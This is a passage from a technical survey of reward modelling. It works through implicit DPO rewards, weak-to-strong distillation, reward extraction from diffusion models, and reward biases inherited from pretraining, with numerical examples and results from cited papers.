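| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 52.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 58.1 |

The model improved at chat and got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. Surprisingly, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts gave a lower average (57.6) than the untrained copy, while a judge of the same size trained on both verdicts and reasons gave a higher average (59.7).

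The formula for the tilted distribution shows what further rounds would do under ideal conditions. Suppose that the ratings never change, that each round reaches its optimum, and that each round's result is the reference model for the next. After k rounds, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β),

so three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the β. In the earlier example, answer C, which is both right and clear, starts at 20% and rises to 53%, 80% and 93% over three rounds at β = 1. The gains shrink as C runs out of rivals.

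The judge's biases grow by the same rule. In the earlier example of raters who slightly favoured longer answers, one round of steering raised the share of longer answers from 50% to 88%. With a judge that has the same preference, a second round would raise it to 98% and a third to 99.8%. In real self-rewarding training, the judge changes too. It may become more accurate and correct some of its earlier errors, or it may rely more on its own habits. Developers can't tell which is happening from the ratings alone, so they need outside evidence such as human labels or tests with known answers.

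### Labels that follow from construction

Developers can label preferences without a judge if they know in advance which answer is likely to be better. They might generate one answer with a prompt that asks for honesty and another with a prompt that asks for deception, and label the first as preferred. They might also label a large model's answer as preferred over a small model's. Neither method requires reading the answers, but some labels will be wrong, because a small model sometimes writes the better answer.

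It is possible to work out exactly what a reward model learns from such labels. Let p₊(y) be the probability that the better source writes answer y, and p₋(y) the probability that the worse source does. Given two answers A and B in random order, the chance that A came from the better source is

p₊(A) p₋(B) / [p₊(A) p₋(B) + p₋(A) p₊(B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p₋(A) p₋(B) turns this into the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

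r(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)].

Suppose the better prompt produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the worse prompt produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. The reward is log 3, or 1.10, for A and log 0.5, or −0.69, for B. The gap of 1.79 gives A an 86% chance of being preferred over B.

This formula doesn't measure quality. If the better prompt also makes answers longer, longer answers get higher rewards, and if the large model has a verbal habit that the small one lacks, answers with that habit get higher rewards too. The two sources should therefore differ in the property the developer wants and in as little else as possible. When both sources are language models with readable probabilities, the developer can compute the log-ratio directly for any answer, without generating labels or fitting a reward model.

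## Extracting a reward from the difference between two language models

The versions of a language model from before and after tuning can together serve as a reward function. DPO trains a language model through its implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. After training, developers can also use this quantity to score unlabelled answers.

### Computing the reward

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and each word of the answer is one token. The table compares two short answers that share their first word.

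| Token | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| "Canberra", after "It's" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| "Sydney", after "It's" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |

The log-ratios sum to 0.47 for "It's Canberra" and −1.83 for "It's Sydney". At β = 1 the reward gap is 2.30, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater would choose Canberra 91% of the time.

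The reward measures how much tuning changed an answer's probability, not the probability itself. An answer whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 2.30, far more than "It's Canberra" gets, although the tuned model produces "It's Canberra" 32 times as often.

An ordinary reward model gives one score for the whole answer, but the log-ratio also gives a value to each token. If the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, this value multiplied by β is exactly the change in q, the forecast of the final reward that guided decoding uses. In the earlier example with answers worth 0, 1 and 2, the forecast at β = 1 is 1.03 before the first word. Starting with "No" raises it to 1.52, so "No" is worth 0.49. Continuing with the clear answer, C, raises the forecast to 2 and is worth 0.48, while continuing with the vague answer, B, lowers it to 1 and is worth −0.52. A token's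 value therefore depends on which alternatives were still open when the model wrote it. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the values are only approximate.

### Relabelling new answers

The most direct use of the implicit reward is to label more training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, applied this to two models that others had already tuned with DPO. Each model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers labelled the answer with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO on these pairs. For the next round, they computed the reward from the newly tuned model and its predecessor.

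The raw reward strongly favoured long answers. Chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The researchers subtracted a small penalty for each character, set so that the average length difference almost disappeared. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference dataset to limit the damage from wrong labels. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, after two more rounds of training.

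| Source of the labels | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| The original dataset again | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| The model itself, prompted as a judge | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| The implicit reward | 20.7 | 27.6 |

The length penalty matters. In the first round with Zephyr, leaving it out lowered the win rate from 19.0 to 15.9.

As in self-rewarding training, the model can improve by training on a reward it produces itself, here computed from its own probabilities. If a second round uses the same β and reaches its optimum, it has the same effect as doubling the original reward. Relabelling therefore pushes the model further in the direction of its first tuning and adds no information about what people want. But it applies the old preferences to the model's current answers, which may be why it worked better than training on the old dataset again. Chen and colleagues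 saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. Their results don't measure human preferences directly, because the original dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback and language models judged the final answers.

### Applying a small model's tuning to a larger one

Tuning a small model takes less computation than tuning a large one, but a large model trained to imitate the small one may pick up its weaknesses. The log-ratio lets developers transfer only the change that tuning made.

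Suppose that in a mathematical proof, a small model gives the correct next step a probability of 0.2 before tuning and 0.4 afterwards. A larger, untuned model already gives it 0.6. Training the larger model to imitate the small one would lower that to 0.4. Instead, the developer can multiply each of the larger model's probabilities by the small model's probability after tuning divided by its probability before. The correct step then gets 0.6 × (0.4/0.2) = 1.2, and the incorrect steps together get 0.4 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.3. Dividing by the total of 1.5 gives the correct step a probability of 0.8.

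*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this product as the distribution that maximizes a reward, the small models' log-ratio, with a KL penalty for diverging from the larger model. The reward depends only on how the small models differ, not on how capable either one is. All three models need a shared vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to a small model before and after reinforcement learning, using the log-ratio between the two versions to reward the larger model.

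*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the log-ratio to generate better training examples. It compares a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, and chooses each token by a weighted sum of the log-ratio and the tuned model's log-probability. It excludes tokens that are far less probable under the tuned model than that model's most probable token. This procedure, contrastive decoding, favours answers with a high implicit reward. A larger model is then trained to imitate these answers, and then trained with DPO to prefer them to its own. The table gives the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

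| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the small model from before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitating the small model from after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitating answers from contrastive decoding | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Ordinary imitation of the tuned small model added less than one point, while contrastive decoding added 10 to 13 points. The gains were smaller when the gap in size between the two models was larger, as with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Tuning may teach a small model skills that a much larger model already has.

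### Distillation as training on a log-ratio

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the ordinary version, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies a probability for each token, as *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. The advantage of a token is

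log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 1.10 and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is −3.00. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that these values have no fixed limit, so one token with a teacher probability near zero can dominate an update. But a 500-token answer yields 500 training signals, whereas reinforcement learning often has only one reward at the end. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) gives this as a main reason for the method's efficiency.

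Unlike the output of a reward model, the advantage changes as the student learns, and it is zero everywhere once the two models match. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that it contains a fixed reward. For any reference model,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = KL(student ‖ reference) − average of log (teacher / reference),

where the average is over tokens drawn from the student. Minimising the left side is therefore the same as maximising the log-ratio of teacher to reference with a KL penalty of equal weight.

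A developer can also give the reward more weight than the penalty. With a weight of λ, the best student's probabilities are proportional to

teacher^λ × reference^(1−λ).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the better one has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.8 under the teacher. At λ = 1, the student copies the teacher and gives the better token a probability of 0.8. At λ = 2, the student gives it 0.94. Going beyond the teacher in this way helps if tuning improved the teacher, but it exaggerates any flaw that the tuning introduced.

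The teacher can even be the same model with more information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), as summarised in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the model first answers a question. The training code then adds feedback, such as a correct solution, to the prompt and recomputes the probability of the original answer. Suppose the model writes a program and gives a wrong variable name a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 once the prompt includes an error message. The log-ratio is −1.10 for that name and may be close to zero for most other tokens, so training mainly corrects the mistake. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage.

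These log-ratios measure agreement with the teacher, which can differ from correctness. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that if a student finds a correct solution the teacher was unlikely to write, distillation teaches the student to avoid it. Its remedy uses a correct answer only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and an incorrect answer only if the teacher assigns it a lower one. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes the opposite problem in self-distillation, where tokens in a wrong answer can still get a positive advantage. Its method uses an answer checker to determine whether the probability of the answer's tokens goes up or down, and the log-ratio only to determine by how much. Both remedies need a way to check answers, which is easier for mathematics than for style or tact.

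*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues more generally that a teacher's reliability, like a reward model's, has to be tested on text the student generates.

### Inferring a reward from outputs alone

Computing a log-ratio requires both models' probabilities, which companies often keep private. Inverse reinforcement learning can work from the models' outputs instead. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained with PPO to write less toxic text. Because they knew the reward used in that training, they could check the reward they recovered against it.

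The researchers treated outputs from the tuned model as good examples and outputs from the original model as bad ones. They then trained a linear layer on top of a frozen language model to give the good examples higher rewards, penalizing incorrect rankings more than they rewarded correct ones. The paper's abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, and the detailed results give 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. These figures come from classifying sentences as toxic or non-toxic, a much narrower task than predicting preferences in general. The researchers also selected toxic and non-toxic sentences for training, so the method did not have to discover what the original reward measured.

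The recovered rewards were good enough to train with. On one test, PPO lowered the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, both rewards lowered it from 23.7% to about 22%. But when the first round of PPO had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified no better than chance, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%.

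Several different rewards fitted the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 training passes. Eight of the good ones classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because it might reflect differences in human preferences. This seems doubtful because all the functions came from one training run on the same data. The differences matter because steering depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. With exact probabilities from a fully optimised model, only β and the constant for each prompt would be unknown.

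### Sensitivity to wording

Even with exact probabilities, a log-ratio may judge new answers poorly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models, which use the log-ratio as the score, with explicit (ordinary) ones, which compute the score from the network's internal representation of the answer. They trained each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in both ways, using the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss.

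The researchers trained both kinds on UltraFeedback or on a mathematics dataset, then tested them on answers of the same type, on answers with similar content but different wording, and on unfamiliar subjects. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers or translate them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same type | 75.2% | 64.6% |
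| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same type | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In a simpler experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

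This follows from how training changes each reward. Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" doubles the relative weight of "Yes" and halves that of "No", but the probabilities must still sum to one.

| Word | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.88 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.18 |
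| "Never" | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.18 |

"Sure" gets the same reward as "Never", even though it means almost the same as "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that in a setting like this one, where the internal representations are fixed and each answer is one token, an implicit reward model can't rank unseen words better than chance. An explicit reward model can do better than chance if its network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly.

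When answers are longer, training can lower the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen answer and raise it for a paraphrase of the rejected one. Raising the probability of a word in the chosen answer takes probability away from words that could replace it, and lowering the probability of a word in the rejected answer gives probability to its replacements.

The researchers also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models classified 99.3% of the test cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones. They couldn't generate a single correct route, so learning to recognise good answers evidently doesn't require learning to write them.

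The objection has limits, because the implicit models did ten points better on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback, though the researchers leave the reason open. Chen and colleagues also found that, on 500 pairs of answers from their own model, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same dataset. A log-ratio may work better on text that the tuned model writes, but one comparison of two reward models is weak evidence for that. The explicit model looks like the safer choice for answers from other sources, or answers worded in unfamiliar ways, when the comparisons are available.

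### Preferences from pretraining

Explicit reward models have a different weakness, which is that they inherit some biases from the language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

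The same difference appeared in the language models' own probabilities, including those of the models that had only been pretrained. To study this difference further, the researchers computed the log-ratio of Llama's probabilities to Gemma's, which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

Raw log-ratios worked badly because they gave high scores to some tokens that neither model would ever write. A meaningless token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other has a log-ratio of 6.9, while a real answer that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 1.4. Christian and colleagues multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This lowers the meaningless token's score to almost zero and the real answer's to 0.35. The weighted score is useful for finding the largest differences between two models, but it is no longer the reward that turns one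 model into the other.

With this score, the token that most favoured Llama was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families on the same comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both families still differed from reward models built from Qwen, a third family. The study tested mostly one-word answers, so it is less clear how much these preferences affect the scores of ordinary, longer answers.

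The log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference model removes some of the preferences the tuned model inherited. If both models give "Freedom" a probability of 0.4, its log-ratio is zero, however unusual that preference may be. Because the ratio contains only what tuning changed, using it to steer the same reference model leaves the original preference in place.

How tuning changes a model depends on the labels. In the earlier example, raters' slight bias toward longer answers raised the longer answer's share from 50% to 88%. The log-ratios are 0.57 for the longer answer and −1.43 for the shorter one. Multiplying the gap of 2.0 by the β of 0.1 gives 0.2, the same reward gap that the bias originally produced. Extraction requires no new labels, but it recovers the mistakes in the old labels along with the preferences, and a developer can't distinguish the two using the models' probabilities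 alone.

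## Extracting a reward from the difference between two diffusion models

The log-ratio of two language models' probabilities can serve as a reward. Developers can't compute this ratio directly for diffusion models, which don't give the probability of a finished image. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) developed a method that uses gradients instead. Subtracting one diffusion model's denoising gradient from another's gives the gradient of the log-ratio, and a small network can learn a reward from that.

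### The relative reward function

The method needs two diffusion models that generate the same kind of output. The base model produces ordinary outputs and the expert model produces better ones. The relative reward function ρ(x, t) gives a number to a noisy sample x at noise level t. Adding its gradient to the base model's denoising gradient, as in reward guidance, turns the base into the expert:

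∇ρ(x, t) = expert's denoising gradient − base's denoising gradient.

Suppose the models generate single numbers instead of images, and write N(m, 1) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. Its log density is −(x − m)²/2 plus a constant, so the gradient is m − x. The table shows the reward for one expert and two possible bases, before any noise is added.

| Base | Expert | Base's gradient | Expert's gradient | Difference | Reward |
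|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | −x | 2 − x | 2 | 2x + constant |
| N(1, 1) | N(2, 1) | 1 − x | 2 − x | 1 | x + constant |

The expert is the same in both rows, but the reward is half as steep for the second base, which is already closer to the expert. Steering the second base with the first base's reward would overshoot and produce N(3, 1). The reward 2x also keeps rising with x, although the expert almost never produces a number as large as 10, so the outputs with the highest reward are not the most typical of the expert. The reward reproduces the expert only when combined with its base model, which makes such large numbers rare.

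The reward also depends on the noise level. A common scheme multiplies the data by a factor α and adds normal noise with variance 1 − α². The first base remains N(0, 1), the expert becomes N(2α, 1), and the reward is 2αx plus a constant. Its slope is 1 at α = 0.5 and zero for pure noise, where the two models are identical. These are exactly the slopes that guidance needs, because at each noise level the log-ratio of the two noisy distributions equals the forecast of the final reward that other guidance methods have to approximate.

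### Existence and uniqueness

Nuti and colleagues prove that exactly one added term makes the base model follow the expert's entire denoising process, if both models start from the same noise and receive the same random noise at every step. This term is the difference between the two models' denoising directions. The proof assumes these directions change smoothly with the input. Matching every step is a stronger condition than producing the same distribution of finished images, because two different denoising processes could produce the same distribution.

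A reward exists only if this term is the gradient of some function. This is true for two perfect models, because each denoising gradient is the gradient of a log-density, and the difference between two gradients is also a gradient. The reward at any point is then the total change along a path to it from a fixed starting point, and every path gives the same total. In the first row of the table, where the slope is 2, the reward at 3 is 6 if the path starts at 0 and 4 if it starts at 1. Moving the starting point only adds a constant to the reward, and this constant can differ between noise levels without affecting guidance.

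### Imperfect models and the training loss

A trained network outputs a direction for every input, but its training doesn't guarantee that these directions are the slopes of a single function. Suppose that in two dimensions the difference between the models at the point (x, y) is

(2 − y/2, x/2).

The 2 contributes a constant component pointing right, and the other terms circulate around the origin. Adding up the changes along one counterclockwise trip around the circle of radius 1 gives π. A reward has only one value at each point, so its changes would add up to 0 over a trip that ends where it started. Therefore, no reward has this gradient.

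Nuti and colleagues therefore project the difference onto the space of gradient fields, which means finding the gradient field with the smallest total squared distance from it. They prove that there is a unique closest field if the squared difference has a finite total over the whole space. Strictly, this field may only be a limit of gradients, but a reward's gradient can come as close to it as desired. The one-dimensional example does not meet the finite-total condition, because the square of a constant difference of 2 has an infinite total over an infinite line.

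The training loss avoids the infinite total by averaging over noisy data:

loss = average over t and x of ‖∇ρ(x, t) − (expert's denoising gradient − base's denoising gradient)‖².

If the data are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, minimising this loss removes the swirl from the two-dimensional example and leaves the reward 2x. The steered base then can't reproduce the swirl, so it only approximates the expert. Because the loss is averaged over the data, training also doesn't constrain the reward in regions without data.

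Each training step adds noise at random levels to a batch of data, runs both diffusion models on it and subtracts one output from the other. It then calculates the gradient of the reward network's output with respect to its input, and adjusts the network's weights to bring this gradient closer to the difference. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the models' gradients at x = 1 are −1 and 1, so the target is 2. If the reward network has a slope of 1.5 there, the loss is 0.25.

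This procedure needs neither preference labels nor access to the agent's environment. A second version generates its own training data by running the two diffusion models, so it doesn't need their original datasets either. Nuti and colleagues trained a reward for a maze in about two hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about 24 hours for a diffusion model. The trained reward network can score a sample in one pass.

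### Finding the goal in a maze

In the first experiments, diffusion models planned the movements of a ball through a maze. A plan is a sequence of positions, velocities and accelerations, and the model denoises the whole sequence at once, as it would an image. For each of four maze layouts, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trips between random points and eight expert models, each on trips to a different goal. They then extracted a reward for each of the 32 experts, repeating the process with five random seeds.

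To find where each reward was highest, they averaged the rewards of all short stretches of movement that passed through each cell of the maze. The peak lay within one cell of the true goal in 78% of the 160 cases. The rate was almost the same in simple and complicated mazes (79% and 78%). It was 75% with 10,000 recorded movements instead of 10 million, though that test covered only 24 cases.

Nuti and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, because a reward can peak in the right place and still be a poor guide elsewhere. Agents trained on the extracted reward earned on average 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The figure was 82% in the easiest maze and 65% in one of the harder ones. This is better evidence than steering the base model, because the new agents had to learn from the reward without using the diffusion models.

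### Steering simulated robots

The next experiments used three simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Nuti and colleagues trained base models on records of poor performance and expert models on records of good performance, then steered each base model with the extracted reward. For comparison, they also steered the base models with a discriminator, a network of the same design trained to tell the two datasets apart.

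The upper half of the table gives the returns of these base models. The lower half gives the returns of better, medium-performance models that were steered with the same rewards but not used to extract them.

| Model and robot | Unsteered | Steered by discriminator | Steered by extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Weak, Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
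| Weak, Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Weak, mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| Medium, Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| Medium, mean | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

The extracted reward raised the weak models' mean return by 4.6 points, while the discriminator hardly changed it. Nearly three quarters of this gain came from Walker2d. The steered weak models remained far below even the unsteered medium ones, so guidance did not turn the base models into experts, although in theory it would.

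The discriminator did poorly even though an ideal one would learn the same reward, since its log-odds that a sample came from the expert data would equal the log-ratio of the two distributions. Guidance uses the slope of the reward, and a classifier can separate two datasets well without learning accurate slopes. The extracted reward is fitted to the slopes directly, which probably explains most of its advantage over the discriminator.

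The results also depend on the strength of the guidance and the denoising step at which it stops. Nuti and colleagues chose both separately for each robot. When they tried higher and lower values, Hopper's average return was 22.3, lower than without steering, although they described the results as stable.

### Stable Diffusion and its safer version

To test the method on images, Nuti and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version designed to avoid violent, hateful and other inappropriate content. They generated one image from each model for each of 4,703 prompts written to draw out unsafe images, and set some aside for testing. The extracted reward distinguished the two models' images with over 90% accuracy, although it had only been trained to match its gradient to the difference between the models. The highest-reward images in each test batch were harmless,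 while the lowest-reward ones were typically disturbing.

The accuracy figure measures how well the reward distinguishes one model's images from the other's. No one rated the images, so the figure doesn't show whether the reward identifies the safer image or the one people prefer. A reward could score well by detecting a difference unrelated to safety, such as a change in colour or composition. Human safety ratings of pairs of images made from the same prompt would have tested whether the reward tracks safety.

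The choice of models also limits what can be learned from the reward. Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as the original and differs only in its sampling procedure, which pushes each image away from a set of undesirable prompts. The extracted reward therefore approximates a rule that people had already written down, rather than a preference that the expert model learned from data. The sampling rule also may not correspond to the gradient of any function, so the projection may discard part of it.

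Nuti and colleagues' evidence that extracted rewards can improve a model's behaviour comes from their maze and robot experiments. They report no experiment that uses an extracted reward to steer an image model.

### Diffusion networks as reward models

Later researchers have trained the network of a single diffusion model on human comparisons to produce a reward model, as others do with language models and vision-language models. Unlike reward extraction, this method gets the preferences from new labels. The diffusion network contributes its knowledge of images and its ability to process noisy ones.

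That ability matters when developers want to reward individual denoising steps. Most large image generators work on latents, which are compressed versions of images that a separate network decodes into pixels. An ordinary reward model can't score a noisy latent directly, so developers first have to estimate the clean latent and decode it, which works poorly at high noise levels.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a diffusion network to score noisy latents directly. It trains on Pick-a-Pic comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, adding random amounts of noise to both images in a pair. This noise can make a label wrong. Suppose people preferred an image for its fine detail, even though the other image matched the prompt better. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the other image may be better once both are noisy.

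The researchers therefore filtered the data with automated scores for beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. In the original data, over 70% of the preferred images scored lower than their rivals on at least one of two such measures. The filter kept 168,539 of 511,840 pairs, where the preferred image scored at least as high on faithfulness and not much lower on beauty. This makes the labels more consistent across noise levels but discards many human choices that conflict with the automated scores.

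During training, the generator produces several possible next latents from the same noisy latent. The reward model picks the best and worst, and the generator learns from this pair with a loss like DPO's. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that training this way is 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than with an earlier step-by-step method that decodes to pixels, and 10 to 28 times faster than with Diffusion-DPO.

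Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, use a diffusion network as a general reward model for finished images. They train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3. Instead of filtering out labels that noise might reverse, they assume that every preference becomes less certain as noise increases. The predicted chance that people prefer the first image is

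Φ(reward gap / √(2v)), where v = 2σ² + 0.01.

Here σ is the noise strength, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. A reward gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 76% for clean images and only 54% at σ = 0.5. To score a finished image, the program either adds noise at one low level, or adds it at several levels and combines the features the network extracts at each.

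Liu and colleagues report that their model clearly beats earlier diffusion-based reward models and narrows the gap to the best vision-language models while using much less computation. It also makes reward gradients easier to use, because the gradients don't have to pass through the decoder.

### Learning the log-ratio from comparisons

Nuti and colleagues start with two models and look for the reward that relates them. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one model and human comparisons, and uses a reward to define the second model. The first model is a diffusion model that proposes crystal structures. The paper writes the distribution that experts would prefer as a tilted distribution with β = 1, in which a neural network supplies the reward. For two crystals with the same number of atoms, the unknown constant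 cancels, so the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards.

Diffusion-DPO needs the same log-ratios but has to approximate them from denoising errors, because it represents the preferred distribution with a second diffusion model. Okabe and colleagues avoid this approximation because they can fit the reward without computing probabilities from the generator. The comparisons still don't determine how strong the tilt should be, because they multiply each reward gap by a fitted scale before predicting the experts' choice. Doubling all the rewards and halving the scale gives the same predictions.

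They applied the method to materials with flat electronic bands, in which an electron's energy hardly changes with its momentum. Such materials may show unusual magnetism or superconductivity. Researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics chose the band diagram they preferred from each pair. Their choices often matched a hand-designed numerical score for flatness, but 21% of the training votes disagreed with it.

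To allow for mistakes, the model assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are reversed. If p is the chance that the reward gives to a choice, the chance of seeing it recorded is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.05, even a label with zero probability under the reward alone gets a 5% probability, so a few mistakes can't distort the fit much. The estimated share of reversed labels was about 5%, far below the 21% that disagreed with the score. The experts also tended to disagree with the score on the same pairs. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, and in 44 of the 45 possible combinations of two experts, the two disagreed with each other less often than they would have if their errors were independent.

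The reward then guides the unchanged generator. At each denoising step, the generator produces 32 candidate continuations, and the sampler favours those with a higher predicted final reward. The sampling is approximate, even though the log-ratio is exact, because a trained network predicts the final reward and the number of candidates is limited.

Okabe and colleagues compared guided and unguided crystals that started from the same noise. A rater who didn't know which was which preferred the guided crystal 65% of the time, excluding ties, and the guided crystal had the better flatness score 57% of the time. The rater co-authored the study, so a panel of outside experts would give stronger evidence. Another test took preferences from a calculated vibration frequency instead of human judgement. The guided crystal had the higher frequency in 75% of 600 comparisons, counting invalid crystals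 as losses.

The researchers see the disagreements with the flatness score as a chance to find materials that the score misses. Of the crystals in the top 10% by learned reward, 28% had no band that the score would count as flat. The generated crystals that the score would reject include two known compounds, KCo₂As₂ and CoGa, whose electronic structures have interesting features. But experts can also share a habit of judging diagrams by eye that doesn't identify useful materials. The paper acknowledges that a band can look flat along part of a diagram without gathering many electron states near the relevant energy. Laboratories have not yet tested the new candidates.

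## Extracting a reward from a single language model

The log-ratio of two language models gives a higher reward to answers that tuning made more probable, so computing it requires the model from both before and after tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that one model is enough. They compute a reward, which they call endogenous, from a model's output scores, without preference labels or further training. For a complete answer, this reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Training toward it therefore makes probable answers more probable, which helps only if those answers are good.

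### From output scores to a reward

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary an output score, or logit. Write s for the text so far and Q(s, a) for the logit of token a. The token's probability is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / (sum of exp(Q(s, b)/α) over all tokens b),

where α is a temperature, normally 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, uses a formula of the same form. One version assumes that writers choose words to get a high total reward but also to vary their choices. It measures variety by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, and α sets how much reward a writer gives up for variety. Such a writer would choose tokens with the probabilities above if Q(s, a) were the token's long-run value, meaning its own reward plus the value of the position it leads to. Fitting these values to existing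 text means maximising the probability of that text, as next-token training already does. Li and colleagues therefore interpret a trained model's logits as long-run values.

The reward for one token is its long-run value minus the value of the next position:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α log (sum of exp(Q(s, b)/α) over all tokens b),

and s′ is the text after adding a. Researchers call this subtraction the inverse soft Bellman step.

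Suppose α is 1 and the model writes a two-token answer. The first position has logits of 2 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", so its value is log(e² + e), or 2.31. After "No", the logits are 3 for "problem" and 0 for "idea", which gives a value of 3.05. The value after the answer ends is 0.

| Token | Logit | Value of the next position | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 3.05 | −1.05 | −0.31 |
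| "problem", after "No" | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.05 |
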